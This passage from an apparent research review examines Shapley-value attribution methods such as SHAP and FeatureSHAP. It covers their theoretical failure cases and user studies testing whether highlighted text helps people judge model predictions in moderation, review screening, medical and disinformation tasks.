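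Programmers met a similar problem with FeatureSHAP, a tool that explains code written by a language model. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which is designed to work with units that programmers recognise. In a request written in English, these units are pieces of text such as the main task and each special condition. The tool removes different combinations of pieces, asks the model for code each time, and measures how similar the new code is to the original. It uses these similarities to estimate a Shapley value for each piece, then colours the pieces according to their values.

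In a survey, 37 people rated six examples for how well the colours reflected the model's behaviour and how useful they were. Most median ratings were 4 out of 5. A minority complained. One wrote that the highlighting "sometimes misses key requirements", and another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted parts well but ignored the rest. Nearly half the participants were doctoral students, all came from the researchers' own network, and nobody measured whether they judged the code correctly. The comments therefore describe a plausible way to miss a bug, but can't show how common the problem is.

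FeatureSHAP misses requirements, perhaps because it measures how much of the code changes. Suppose the request includes the condition "if the folder is empty, return an empty list". Without this condition, the model might write almost the same program, minus one line. The two versions would be very similar, so the condition would get a low value, even though the model used it and the program would fail without that line. Checking whether the program still passes its tests would better measure how much the condition matters to the programmer.

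Vitale and colleagues also tested whether FeatureSHAP ignores irrelevant text. They inserted nonsense sentences that left the model's output unchanged. On average, FeatureSHAP gave these sentences 1% to 5% of the total credit, while random assignment gave them 16% to 19%. The test is useful, but it doesn't address the programmers' complaint, which was about important text.

### Zero credit for a feature that matters

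Theorists have asked whether these failures come from particular models and displays or from Shapley values themselves. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the method's mathematical appeal doesn't make it suited to what people want from an explanation. Later work produced exact counterexamples.

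Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the model's output. They describe a classifier with three yes-or-no features, whose output equals the second feature if the first is "yes" and the third feature if the first is "no". When all three are "yes", the first and second together guarantee the output, so the first feature is relevant even though its Shapley value is exactly 0.

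In SHAP's defense, a value of 0 for the first feature is not absurd in this case. Switching that feature to "no" would leave the output at "yes", because the third feature is also "yes".

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an example where that reply doesn't work. The model has two yes-or-no features, A and B. With one choice of numbers, it has the following outputs.

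| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | −2 |
| no | yes | 2 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. Once A is "yes", the output is 1 whatever B is. To compute the Shapley values, we treat each hidden feature as equally likely to be "yes" or "no" and average the output. The average is 0.5 with both features hidden, 1 with only A visible, 1.5 with only B visible, and 1 with both visible. A adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and subtracts 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 0. B adds 1 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its value is 0.5. Highlighting based on these values would colour only B and leave A unmarked, even though A settles the output.

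The two effects of A cancel, much as the two effects of "good" nearly canceled in "not good". *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) warns that values like these will lead people to overlook important features and spend time on unimportant ones.

The 2023 papers called Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed, but in 2025 Marques-Silva and colleagues instead blamed the function that assigns a value to each set of visible features. SHAP uses the model's average output as that value. Their proposed score uses a different function, based on which features guarantee the output. In the example, a rule that assigns 1 to any set of features that guarantees the output, and 0 to any other set, would give all the credit to A. This is a sensible repair for anyone who wants to know what was sufficient for an output, but it still describes the model, so it can't highlight a passage that the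 model ignores.

These examples are small, and every combination of inputs in them is equally likely, which is far from true of language. They prove that the failure can occur but don't show how often it occurs in text.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A complete method obeys the sum rule, and a linear one gives a feature that acts independently of the others the value it would have on its own. If the model is flexible, as neural networks are, a person who sees only the output of such a method can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when inferring how the model would respond to a change in a feature. This is because many models have the same attribution but respond differently, as the two sentiment models with the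 same colours for "not good" did.

A Shapley value of zero doesn't mean that the model is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated rules for admitting patients as having no effect on the trial's outcome because their Shapley values were close to zero.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that SHAP misleads people about every model. It also doesn't apply if the model is known to be simple, such as a linear one. The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover words that are either hidden or visible. Still, the theorem is a good reason not to treat pale highlighting as proof that the model ignored a passage.

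Overlapping information also limits attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking of them can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. In its example, a lender's model uses both income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 rounds of training on the same data, SHAP could rank each of them first about half the time. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves related features tied.

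The theorem concerns a feature's importance across a whole dataset, not the colours on one document. But a similar problem could arise when a document makes the same point twice, since one version of a model might rely on the first statement and the next version on the second. Averaging the attributions from both versions would give each statement a medium shade, which is steadier but doesn't help either stand out.

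### What a pale passage can reveal to an auditor

For someone checking the model, a pale deciding passage can be the most useful thing on the page, even though it has so far counted against attribution. Suppose a hospital uses software to match CVs to nursing posts, and an auditor finds that the line about a nursing licence is pale in every CV. The software may be ranking applicants without considering the one qualification they must have. A task-specific highlight would mark the licence in every CV, so it would not reveal this problem.

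Vitale and colleagues make this point about requirements in a code request that the highlighting leaves pale. Either the model ignored the requirement, and the code may be wrong, or it would have written the same code without it. Both are worth knowing, and one participant in their survey said the highlights would help them write a better request. Dhara and Sheth likewise recommend using explanations to diagnose moderation systems, not to improve their performance. The SHAP group's poor results in the matching experiment don't count against using attribution for diagnosis, because the participants' task was to choose an article, not to judge the matcher.

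The defence is convincing as long as the auditor investigates pale passages, because their credit may have been split between repeated statements, spread over a long sentence or cancelled out. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and running the model again. For the Calbuco article, an auditor could use the following tests.

| Change to the article | Effect on the score | Likely reason the passage was pale |
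|---|---|---|
| Delete the river sentence | Clear fall | Credit spread over many words, or opposite effects that cancelled |
| Delete the sentence, then every other mention of the rivers | Clear fall only after the second step | Repeated evidence |
| Delete every mention of the rivers | Almost none | The model barely uses the fact |

Changing the sentence so that the rivers fell instead of rising would also help. If the score stays the same, the model may be responding to the topic rather than the claim. This edit keeps the sentence natural, so it avoids the problem of what to put in place of deleted words.

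All of this requires the auditor to know which passage ought to matter. Kim and colleagues could see that SHAP had missed the river sentence because they had marked the important parts of the article by hand. An editor making a decision has no such marks, so a pale passage looks like any other text they can skip. An auditor without hand-marked documents could use a task-specific highlighter to suggest passages, then run the tests on those that are dark in its display but pale in the attribution display.

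## Do attribution highlights improve decisions in other tasks?

SHAP highlights made people worse at matching summaries to articles, but that result comes from one task with one weak matching model. Researchers have also tested attribution highlights on toxic comments, fake reviews, product reviews and medical articles. The highlights often changed what people noticed or how quickly they decided, but seldom made them more accurate. The clearest gain in accuracy came in a task where people could improve simply by agreeing with the model.

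### Toxic comments

People disagree about what counts as toxic, so *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) used raters' judgments to define the correct answers. First, 108 people rated comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with 54 people rating each comment. Another 480 people then estimated what share of those raters had found each comment toxic, choosing from four bands: under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, and over 75%. Each of these 480 people judged 48 comments and earned $1.25 plus five cents per correct answer.

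The researchers put 80 people in each of six conditions. In four of them, people saw a model's prediction, red highlights on the text the model had selected as toxic, both, or neither. The model was the one with an adversary described earlier, so the highlights showed exactly what the final prediction used. In the other two, the prediction came with sparser highlights. One set marked only the passage that best supported an accurate prediction. The other marked only keywords that a much simpler classifier had learned to treat as toxic, regardless of context.

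| What people saw | Correct band | Band too low | Band too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.544 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Highlights only | 0.514 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 0.525 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 0.524 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
| Prediction and one passage | 0.526 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keywords | 0.518 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |
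| The model on its own | 0.375 | 0.396 | 0.229 | – |

Carton and colleagues call the two kinds of error false negatives and false positives. The three shares in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding, so a false negative here seems to mean any answer in too low a band, not only a toxic comment judged harmless.

Adding highlights to the prediction barely changed accuracy, which was 0.524 with highlights and 0.525 without. People were faster with highlights, taking 9.95 seconds per comment instead of 11.87 (p = 0.032). They presumably took longer with the prediction alone because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. The time saving remained when the researchers excluded 22 people with unusually low accuracy. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.05 in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

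Highlights without a prediction changed the kind of mistake people made. The share of answers that were too low rose from 0.276 to 0.353 (p = 0.004), while the share that were too high fell from 0.179 to 0.133 (p = 0.034). Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the red text and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. The model also tends to highlight nothing in a comment that it scores as harmless. If it misses a veiled insult, the comment usually appears with no red text, which people can take as a sign that it is harmless.

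The people who saw predictions behaved similarly. Highlights made them less likely to agree with a prediction that a comment was toxic and more likely to agree with a prediction that it wasn't. They could judge a red word harmless in context, but when a comment had no red, they had no highlighted word to dispute. This is a concern for moderation, where missing abuse is often the more serious error.

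The keyword highlights did about as well as those from the more sophisticated model. But the comparison is weak, because the model predicted that about half the comments were non-toxic, and all the versions highlighted little or nothing in those.

Carton and colleagues suggest a reason the highlights didn't improve accuracy. People can usually see which words in a short comment might offend. The hard part is estimating how many others would object, and a red highlight on an insult doesn't help with that.

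### Why the sample contained so many errors

The model chose the right band for 86% of the full collection of comments, most of which were harmless, so a random sample would have contained few mistakes for people to catch. The researchers instead built each set of 48 from 12 comments per band, six that the model had classified correctly and six that it had not. This made the model's accuracy 50% by the original labels. By the new raters' opinions, it was only 37.5%, well below that of people working alone.

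They chose this sample because an explanation is useful only if it helps people overturn the model's mistakes more often than its correct answers. When the model is much more accurate than the people, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to accept the model's answers.

A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Write h for people's accuracy on their own and m for the model's. Suppose highlights make people switch to the model's answer in a fraction r of the cases where they would have disagreed with it, regardless of who was right. Then

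change in accuracy = r × (m − h)

When people switch to the model's answer, they gain a correct answer if only the model was right and lose one if only they were right. The first kind of case exceeds the second by m − h, the model's accuracy minus the person's, as a share of all cases. Suppose people are right 55% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and people switch in a third of disagreements, regardless of who is right. Their accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, even though they have learned nothing about when to trust the model. The same behaviour gains nothing if the model and the people are equally accurate, and it lowers people's accuracy if the model is worse.

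The toxicity results are close to what this kind of blind switching would produce. Showing the prediction raised agreement with the model from 43.2% to 53.5%, so people gave up about 18% of their disagreements. The formula then predicts a fall in accuracy of 0.18 × (0.544 − 0.375), or about 0.03. The actual fall was 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Adding highlights barely changed agreement (53.3%), so there is little sign that they helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

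An error-rich sample also has the drawback that people had many chances to see the model make mistakes, after the instructions had warned them that it was "not entirely reliable". Moderators who use a model that is right 86% of the time would probably trust it more. That extra trust would help them on most comments, but it would also make them less likely to catch the model's errors, which are the main reason to have a person check.

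### Hotel reviews and product reviews

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. As mentioned earlier, attribution highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and random highlights raised it by 7. Showing people two similar reviews instead of highlights raised accuracy by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 11.

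As Carton and colleagues point out, the model was more accurate than the people in this experiment, so the highlights could have helped simply by persuading people to accept its predictions. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) report that people in such cases usually do better than they would alone, but worse than the model. Someone who accepted every prediction without reading the explanation would have done better. The experiment is therefore a poor argument for using highlights to help people supervise a model.

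Highlights might still be useful for teaching people something. In related work on fake reviews, the word "Chicago" predicted that a review was fake. Qu and colleagues suggest this may be because genuine guests tend to mention a neighbourhood rather than the whole city. Few readers would notice this by themselves. But a highlight on "Chicago" doesn't explain why the word matters, so a reader has to either trust it or dismiss it as odd.

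The 7-point gain from random highlights is harder to explain. Random highlights don't indicate which words the model relied on, so people could not have used them to follow its reasoning. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more slowly or look for details they would otherwise have missed.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations could produce complementary performance, where a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions with advice from a model about as accurate as they were, so they could not improve simply by deferring to it. The model's advice led to complementary performance, but explanations did not increase it. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

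With m and h nearly equal, the formula predicts exactly this increase in agreement without an increase in accuracy. Guo and colleagues put the measured effects in the sentiment tasks between −2 and +1 percentage points, across two sets of reviews (books and beer) and four ways of explaining the prediction. The control group already saw the model's confidence, so these figures measure only what an explanation added to it. Even explanations prepared by an expert had about zero effect in both sets, so a better attribution method would probably not have changed the result.

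### How much could an ideal reader gain?

The contrast between the hotel and sentiment results raises the question of how much an explanation could have helped in each task. Guo and colleagues developed a framework in 2025 to measure this. They cite a large 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions, and argue that such results are hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible.

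The framework imagines an ideal reader who knows how often each piece of information goes with each true answer, and always makes the best choice given that knowledge. Write R for the average score this reader would get with some given information. Then

value of the text = R(text) − R(no information)

value of the highlights on their own = R(highlights) − R(no information)

room that people leave = R(text) − R(people's unaided answers)

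Suppose half of a set of reviews are fake, so the ideal reader scores 50% without seeing anything. Suppose this reader would score 90% with the full text, 70% with only the highlights, and 60% with only the answers that ordinary people gave. The text then adds 40 points, and the highlights alone add 20. People's answers add only 10, which leaves 30 points of the text's information unused, so an explanation has plenty of room to help. If the reader could score 88% from people's answers, even the best explanation could add only 2 points.

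These are all limits on what someone could achieve. Guo and colleagues measure the actual effect of an explanation by experimentally comparing people's scores with and without the explanation.

One of their results is that highlights don't help an ideal reader who already has the text and the model's prediction. The software computes the highlights from those two things, so they can't contain any further information about the true answer. Any benefit must therefore come from making up for the limits of real readers, who get tired, overlook passages and don't know which words tend to go with which answers. In this sense, attribution is only a reading aid and should be compared with other reading aids.

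Guo and colleagues could not apply the definitions directly to raw text. Every review is different, so an ideal reader could memorise the answer to each one and score 100%. They instead grouped similar reviews and checked that the reader did about as well on reviews held back from the calculation. Their estimates therefore depend somewhat on the grouping.

For the hotel reviews, people's unaided answers improved on having no information by only about 10 points, roughly a fifth of the gain the texts could provide. The highlights and the example reviews each provided about 40% to 50% of that possible gain on their own, and they contained some of the information people had missed. Most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a book, and in the sentiment tasks nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to the information already in people's answers. The one exception, an explanation of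 the model's preferred answer in the book reviews, raised people's accuracy by only about 1 point.

Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted the disappointing sentiment results if applied before the experiment. This is plausible, but they made the calculation afterwards and for only two studies, so a correct prediction about a new experiment would be much stronger evidence. The framework also doesn't explain the benefit from random highlights, which should contain no information about whether a review is fake.

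Guo and colleagues use the framework to challenge Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify an answer. An explanation could also help indirectly, for example by showing people that the model is unreliable on a certain kind of text, so that they rely more on their own knowledge. The objection seems right in principle, but in studies of text so far, people have rarely had much success using highlights this way.

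They advise running a pilot without any explanations first. If people already do well, or if their errors are unrelated to what the highlights mark, a developer can skip the larger experiment.

### When the question is about the model

Attribution should be more likely to help when people have to judge the prediction itself. In alert processing, for example, a model flags a case, such as a possible fraud, and a person decides whether the alert is correct. Weerts and colleagues tested this in the SHAP experiments mentioned earlier. They used tabular data, so wording and context could not confuse participants.

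In their first experiment, 102 students checked predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged each of ten cases twice, first with only the data and the model's confidence, then after seeing the SHAP values. Accuracy hardly changed, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of 5 points or more in either direction, which is stronger evidence than simply failing to find an effect. However, each case had only five features, so people could easily consider all of them without help.

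The second experiment used 13 features to predict whether pupils would pass mathematics, and 57 people took part. It also found no significant effect, but its estimate was much less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of SHAP values ranges from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

The written comments from this experiment are more informative, because they show that SHAP drew people's attention to features they would otherwise have mostly ignored. For one pupil, 2 of 20 people mentioned the number of absences when they had no SHAP values, compared with 11 of 29 when SHAP gave absences a large value. For another, 1 of 17 people mentioned plans for higher education without SHAP values, compared with 8 of 27 with them. There was no sign that this attention improved people's judgement.

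In the first experiment, students said that when the SHAP values matched their intuition, they took this as evidence that the alert was correct, and when the values didn't match, they mentally adjusted the model's confidence. But the values can match intuition even when the alert is wrong, or conflict with it when the alert is correct. Apart from the data, the students mentioned the model's confidence most often, which worried Weerts and colleagues because confidence scores are often inaccurate.

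*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) proposes a task that suits attribution better. In earlier studies, people typically saw some texts with the model's outputs and explanations, then guessed its output on new texts. Many of these studies found no definite benefit from the explanations. In the new task, people edit a text to make the model less confident in its answer, and can watch the prediction and explanation change as they type. They need to know which words change the model's confidence, which attribution is meant to show.

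Highlights also have to meet a higher standard when people can experiment with the text. Someone who suspects that "wonderful" is driving a prediction can delete the word and look at the new score. Highlights are worth showing only if they help more than this test does, perhaps by pointing out words the person would not have thought to try.

### Experts and medical articles

Qu and colleagues ran another test in which the model made many errors, this time on medical abstracts. Their 30 participants had a graduate degree in a scientific or technical field or were studying for one. Each judged whether the model had assigned articles to the right topic, such as mortality within research on COVID-19. They saw 12 articles as plain text and 12 with the model's confidence and highlights on the sentences that most influenced its prediction. Half of the predictions in each set were wrong. Showing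 this information improved participants' opinion of the system and of the task, but not their decisions.

The way the software coloured the sentences may be part of the reason. It ran the topic classifier on each sentence separately to get a probability P, then set the depth of colour to

max(0, P − 0.5) / 0.5

A sentence with a probability of 0.8 got a colour depth of 0.6, and any sentence below 0.5 got no colour. The display could therefore show only evidence that an article belonged to the topic. For half of the articles, the correct decision was to disagree with the model, and a sentence that clearly pointed to another topic would have had the same blank background as the irrelevant sentences around it.

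Interviews revealed other obstacles. Participants had to find out what words such as "plasma" meant and what topics such as immunology covered. Highlights can show where a technical term occurs, but not what it means or whether it is enough to place an article in a topic.

Specialists don't have this problem with vocabulary, but those in a later study also found highlights of little use. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by type, such as randomised trial or systematic review. The software highlighted words according to the model's attention weights and showed the probability of the model's predicted label.

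Across article types and highlight styles, the experts' average ratings of the highlighted words were mostly between 1.6 and 2.6 out of 5, while they rated the model's stated probability above 4. The model was so accurate, with an average F1 of 0.97, that they may have needed little else. Experts also know where in an abstract to look for the study design, so highlights add little.

Carvallo and colleagues measured opinions rather than accuracy, and five people are too few to represent the medical profession. Attention weights are also a disputed form of explanation, so SHAP might have received better ratings. Still, the result is a useful contrast with the matching experiment, where most volunteers called their highlights helpful even when the highlights made them less accurate.

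### Highlights compared with written reasons

A highlight marks a phrase but doesn't show why it matters. Software can also explain a prediction in sentences, and two studies have compared these written explanations with highlights.

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas et al., 2024) tested 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists on eight news items. Participants rated how truthful each item was, saw a rating they believed came from an AI system, and then rated the item again. The researchers had prepared the supposed AI ratings and explanations themselves, and they deliberately made the ratings wrong for two items, one true and one fake.

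Each participant used one of three versions. The basic version gave only the system's rating. The highlight version also marked emotional language and passages relevant to the story's truth, and estimated how hard the text was to read. The written version gave a short explanation instead. People chose the highlights by hand, so the study tested highlighting as a format, not SHAP or any other attribution method.

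Across all three versions, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% after they saw the system's rating. The system was right 75% of the time, so always adopting its rating would have given them only 75%. They must have rejected some of its wrong ratings, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately chosen clearly true or clearly fake stories for the system to get wrong. The journalists' accuracy rose only from 88% to 89%.

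Written reasons appeared to help crowdworkers most. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers in the highlight version (p = 0.02), but not in the written version (p = 0.32). Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought lay people close to expert level, but the evidence is limited. Each version had only eight to ten journalists, so a real gap could easily fail to reach significance. The gap wasn't significant in the basic version either (p = 0.06). The researchers also didn't directly compare crowdworkers' accuracy between versions, so the study doesn't show whether written reasons helped them more than highlights did.

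The two kinds of explanation also contained different information. The written reasons could draw on fact-checking websites and general knowledge, whereas the highlights could only mark words already in the article. A fake story rarely contains the fact that disproves it, so a highlight can point to a claim that needs checking, but the reader usually has to check it elsewhere. The extra facts could therefore explain the advantage of written reasons in this task.

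Both kinds of explanation increased crowdworkers' trust in the system, and Schmitt and colleagues report that the written explanations in particular led to over-reliance. On the two items the system got wrong, both crowdworkers and journalists became less accurate after seeing its output, although the journalists were less inclined to follow it.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared the formats on detecting fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people about what makes a review seem fake. The signs mentioned included promotional language, contradictions, too much detail and a lack of any criticism. The researchers turned these into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained the result in everyday terms. They compared these explanations with highlights produced by applying layer-wise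 relevance propagation to a separate classifier.

In an online study, 166 people saw highlights and written reasons side by side for six reviews and compared them on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). They rated the written reasons better on every measure.

| Measure | Average rating | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
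| Ease of understanding | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Mental effort (positive = less effort) | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The effect size is the average divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The statistical tests treated the 996 sets of ratings as independent, although each person supplied six of them. That makes the reported p-values too small, but the preferences are strong enough to remain significant after a correction. Apart from mental effort, the measures were so closely correlated (0.87 to 0.99) that people may have given one general verdict several times, so the table doesn't contain six separate findings.

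One of the reviews shows what people liked about the written explanations. The reviewer says they bought the product for a daughter at Christmas and, a few lines later, for a son's birthday. The written explanation pointed out the contradiction. Highlights could colour "daughter" and "son", but the reader would still have to work out that the two statements conflict. Some participants wanted the two formats combined, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

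All of these results are ratings. Naveed and colleagues asked people whether an explanation helped them make a better decision, but didn't measure whether their decisions improved. The design also favoured the written reasons. The prompt asked ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and the model had classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw a convincing reason for a wrong answer. The two explanations also described different models, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the classifier's quality.

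The written reasons may not have been faithful either. The researchers designed them to match how people think about reviews, not how the model reached its answer, and they say they accept this trade-off. That may be fine for a shopper judging a review, who can check the contradiction about the presents directly. It would be a serious problem for an auditor, who could read a sensible paragraph about contradictions while the model was responding to something else.

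Written reasons therefore share the weakness that Bansal and colleagues found in explanations generally, perhaps more severely. If an explanation works mostly by persuading people, making it clearer and more convincing will help when the model is right and do more damage when it is wrong. The crowdworkers' over-reliance in the disinformation study is a warning of this risk. A fair comparison of the two formats would use the same model for both, include many wrong predictions, and count correct decisions.

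### Which tasks are likely to benefit

These studies are too different to average, but they suggest that highlights are worth trying only where people miss something without them. Accuracy improved only on the hotel reviews, where people missed a lot, whereas they missed very little in the sentiment tasks.

For highlights to help, the reader's difficulty should also be in finding the relevant text. In the toxicity task, people could see the offensive words and still not know how others would react to them. In the medical task, they could find the technical terms and still be unsure what the topic covered. Highlights are poorly suited to either problem. They make more sense when a recognisable passage answers the question and the reader might not find it in time, as in the hard matching questions, where the Semantic highlights helped.

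Highlights could save only a second or two on a Wikipedia comment, which took about ten seconds to read and judge. They could save more time on longer documents, as the small pilot with legal editors suggested, but attribution can help only if the model has learned to use the passages that the reader needs.

Whether highlights help also depends on why a person is involved. If the model is much more accurate than its users and its occasional mistakes do little harm, highlights that encourage agreement could raise average accuracy. Telling users how accurate the model has been might do the same with less clutter, and automating the decision might do better still. If the person's job is to catch the model's mistakes, greater agreement is a risk, and none of these experiments gives good reason to expect attribution highlights to improve accuracy.

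A developer can test whether highlights help people judge the model's answers or only persuade people to accept them. The test requires measuring the accuracy of the model (m), of people alone (h), and of people with highlights, as well as the share of cases in which highlights make people switch to the model's answer (r). If highlights raise people's accuracy by no more than r × (m − h), persuasion is enough to explain the gain. A larger gain would suggest that the highlights helped people tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

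## What happens when some of the highlights are wrong?

Ramírez and colleagues decided in advance how many of the highlights would be useful, whereas most highlighting experiments use whatever a method produces. They found that good highlights made people faster but not clearly more accurate, and that bad highlights could make people less accurate.

### Three screening tasks

Crowdworkers answered one of three questions about each document: whether the study in a research paper's abstract involved adults aged 60 or over, whether the study involved technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book.

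The researchers got highlights of varying quality by asking workers to classify the documents and mark the text that supported their answers. Two researchers then graded the 2,722 highlights. A good highlight contained enough information for the right decision. A suboptimal one could help, although the document had a better passage. A neutral one gave no information either way, and a bad one could lead the reader to the wrong answer. For the question about older adults, "participants aged 65 to 80" would be good, and a mention of "aged care" in a study of young nurses would be bad.

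Ramírez and colleagues counted good and suboptimal highlights as useful. Four groups of workers saw useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of their documents, and misleading or uninformative highlights on the rest. In the 33% group, for example, a page of three documents had one useful highlight and two poor ones. A fifth group saw several people's highlights merged into one display, and a sixth saw plain text. The instructions said that the highlights "might" help.

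### Faster, but not clearly more accurate

The first experiment collected 14,085 judgements from 1,337 workers.

| Question | Median accuracy, plain text | Median accuracy, all highlights useful | Median time, plain text | Median time, fastest highlight group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 0.67 | 0.78 | 12.75 s | 12.41 s (merged) |
| Social technology | 0.67 | 0.67 | 32.52 s | 18.51 s (0% useful) |
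| Book reviews | 0.94 | 0.94 | 15.62 s | 9.45 s (100% useful) |

The six groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on the older-adults question (p = 0.51), although accuracy appeared higher with useful highlights. On the social technology question, the only significant difference was between the 100% and 0% groups. On the book reviews, the 33% group was significantly less accurate than every other group, including the plain-text group. This is the experiment's only direct evidence that highlights can be worse than none, and it comes from a question that people otherwise found easy.

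The experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Workers on the two abstract questions made only eight or nine judgements each on average, so each worker's accuracy is a coarse measure.

The effect on speed is clearer. On the social technology and book questions, workers who saw only useful highlights were significantly faster than those who saw plain text. They were not significantly faster on the older-adults question, probably because people can quickly scan an abstract for an age or the words "older adults" without help.

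A later experiment with law students showed a similar pattern. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 students legal complaints to review. AI-generated highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. A one-sentence summary made no difference, and combining it with highlighting saved less time than highlighting alone.

### More demanding work

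Ramírez and colleagues then made the social technology task harder, using only long abstracts. One version showed six documents per page instead of three, and the other kept three per page but had twelve pages instead of six. In both, they compared plain text with highlights that were useful on 83% of documents.

| Version | Judgements | Workers | Median time, plain text | Median time, highlights | Time saved |
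|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six documents per page | 864 | 76 | 23.43 s | 13.09 s | 44% |
| Twelve pages | 1,617 | 179 | 31.45 s | 20.65 s | 34% |

Median accuracy was 0.67 in every group. The time saved would substantially reduce costs for an organisation that pays people by the hour.

Highlights also made people more willing to take on the task. With six documents per page, many workers left without submitting the first page. Of those assigned to highlights, 41% took on the task, compared with 23% of those assigned to plain text.

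The researchers acknowledge that this difference complicates the comparison. The people who stuck with plain text were probably more committed, so their accuracy may have been unusually high, which would hide a benefit from highlighting. They may also have read more carefully than average, which would exaggerate the time highlighting saved.

### How much harm does a bad highlight do?

Ramírez and colleagues grouped the judgements by the grade of highlight on each document and computed F1 for each group. For the social technology question in the first experiment, judgements on plain text had an F1 of 0.717.

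| Share of documents with useful highlights | Bad | Neutral | Suboptimal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.700 | – | – |
| 33% | 0.178 | 0.685 | 0.589 | 0.731 |
| 66% | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.556 | 0.725 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.710 | 0.744 |

Good highlights raised scores by at most 0.027 over plain text, while bad ones lowered them by at least 0.166, about six times as much. The gains were similarly small on the other two questions. In the 100% group, good highlights raised the score from 0.830 to 0.845 for older adults and from 0.937 to 0.960 for books.

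The highlighting may not have caused the whole loss. Many of the bad highlights came from workers who had tried to justify an answer, and a document that misled one worker could easily mislead another without any highlighting. The researchers wrote some highlights themselves where a document lacked a good or bad one, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Another reason for caution is that suboptimal highlights scored well below neutral ones in the two mixed groups, which is hard to explain unless the documents also differed in difficulty or the scores rest on few judgements.

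### When every highlight is bad

The 0% group was significantly faster than the 33% group, even though it saw only poor highlights, and on the book reviews it was also more accurate. Ramírez and colleagues guess that workers in the 0% group learned to ignore the highlights and looked elsewhere in the text. Someone who finds one useful highlight in three has a reason to keep checking them, and loses time, and sometimes accuracy, when a highlight is poor.

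An experiment on cockpit displays suggests that people can ignore uninformative highlighting. In *The Effect of Symbology Location and Format on Attentional Deployment*, Johnson, Liao and Tse (2003) asked eight students to find a target among nine aircraft symbols. In some trials, about half the symbols were brighter than the rest, but a bright symbol was no more likely to be the target than a dim one. The students found bright and dim targets equally quickly. With eight people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and finding a symbol is much simpler than judging a text.

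In this field, the validity of highlighting means the degree to which it predicts the target. Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues found in *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance* that validity affected search times on realistic Space Shuttle displays, and that valid highlighting helped with the poorly laid-out ones.

Some of the evidence from Ramírez and colleagues fits the idea that workers learn how far to trust highlights. Workers with highlights became less likely to make mistakes as they progressed through a task, while workers with plain text did not. The F1 scores fit less well. If trusting highlights makes the bad ones more harmful, bad highlights should have done the most harm in the 66% group, where workers had the best reason to trust highlights, but they did the least harm there (F1 of 0.551).

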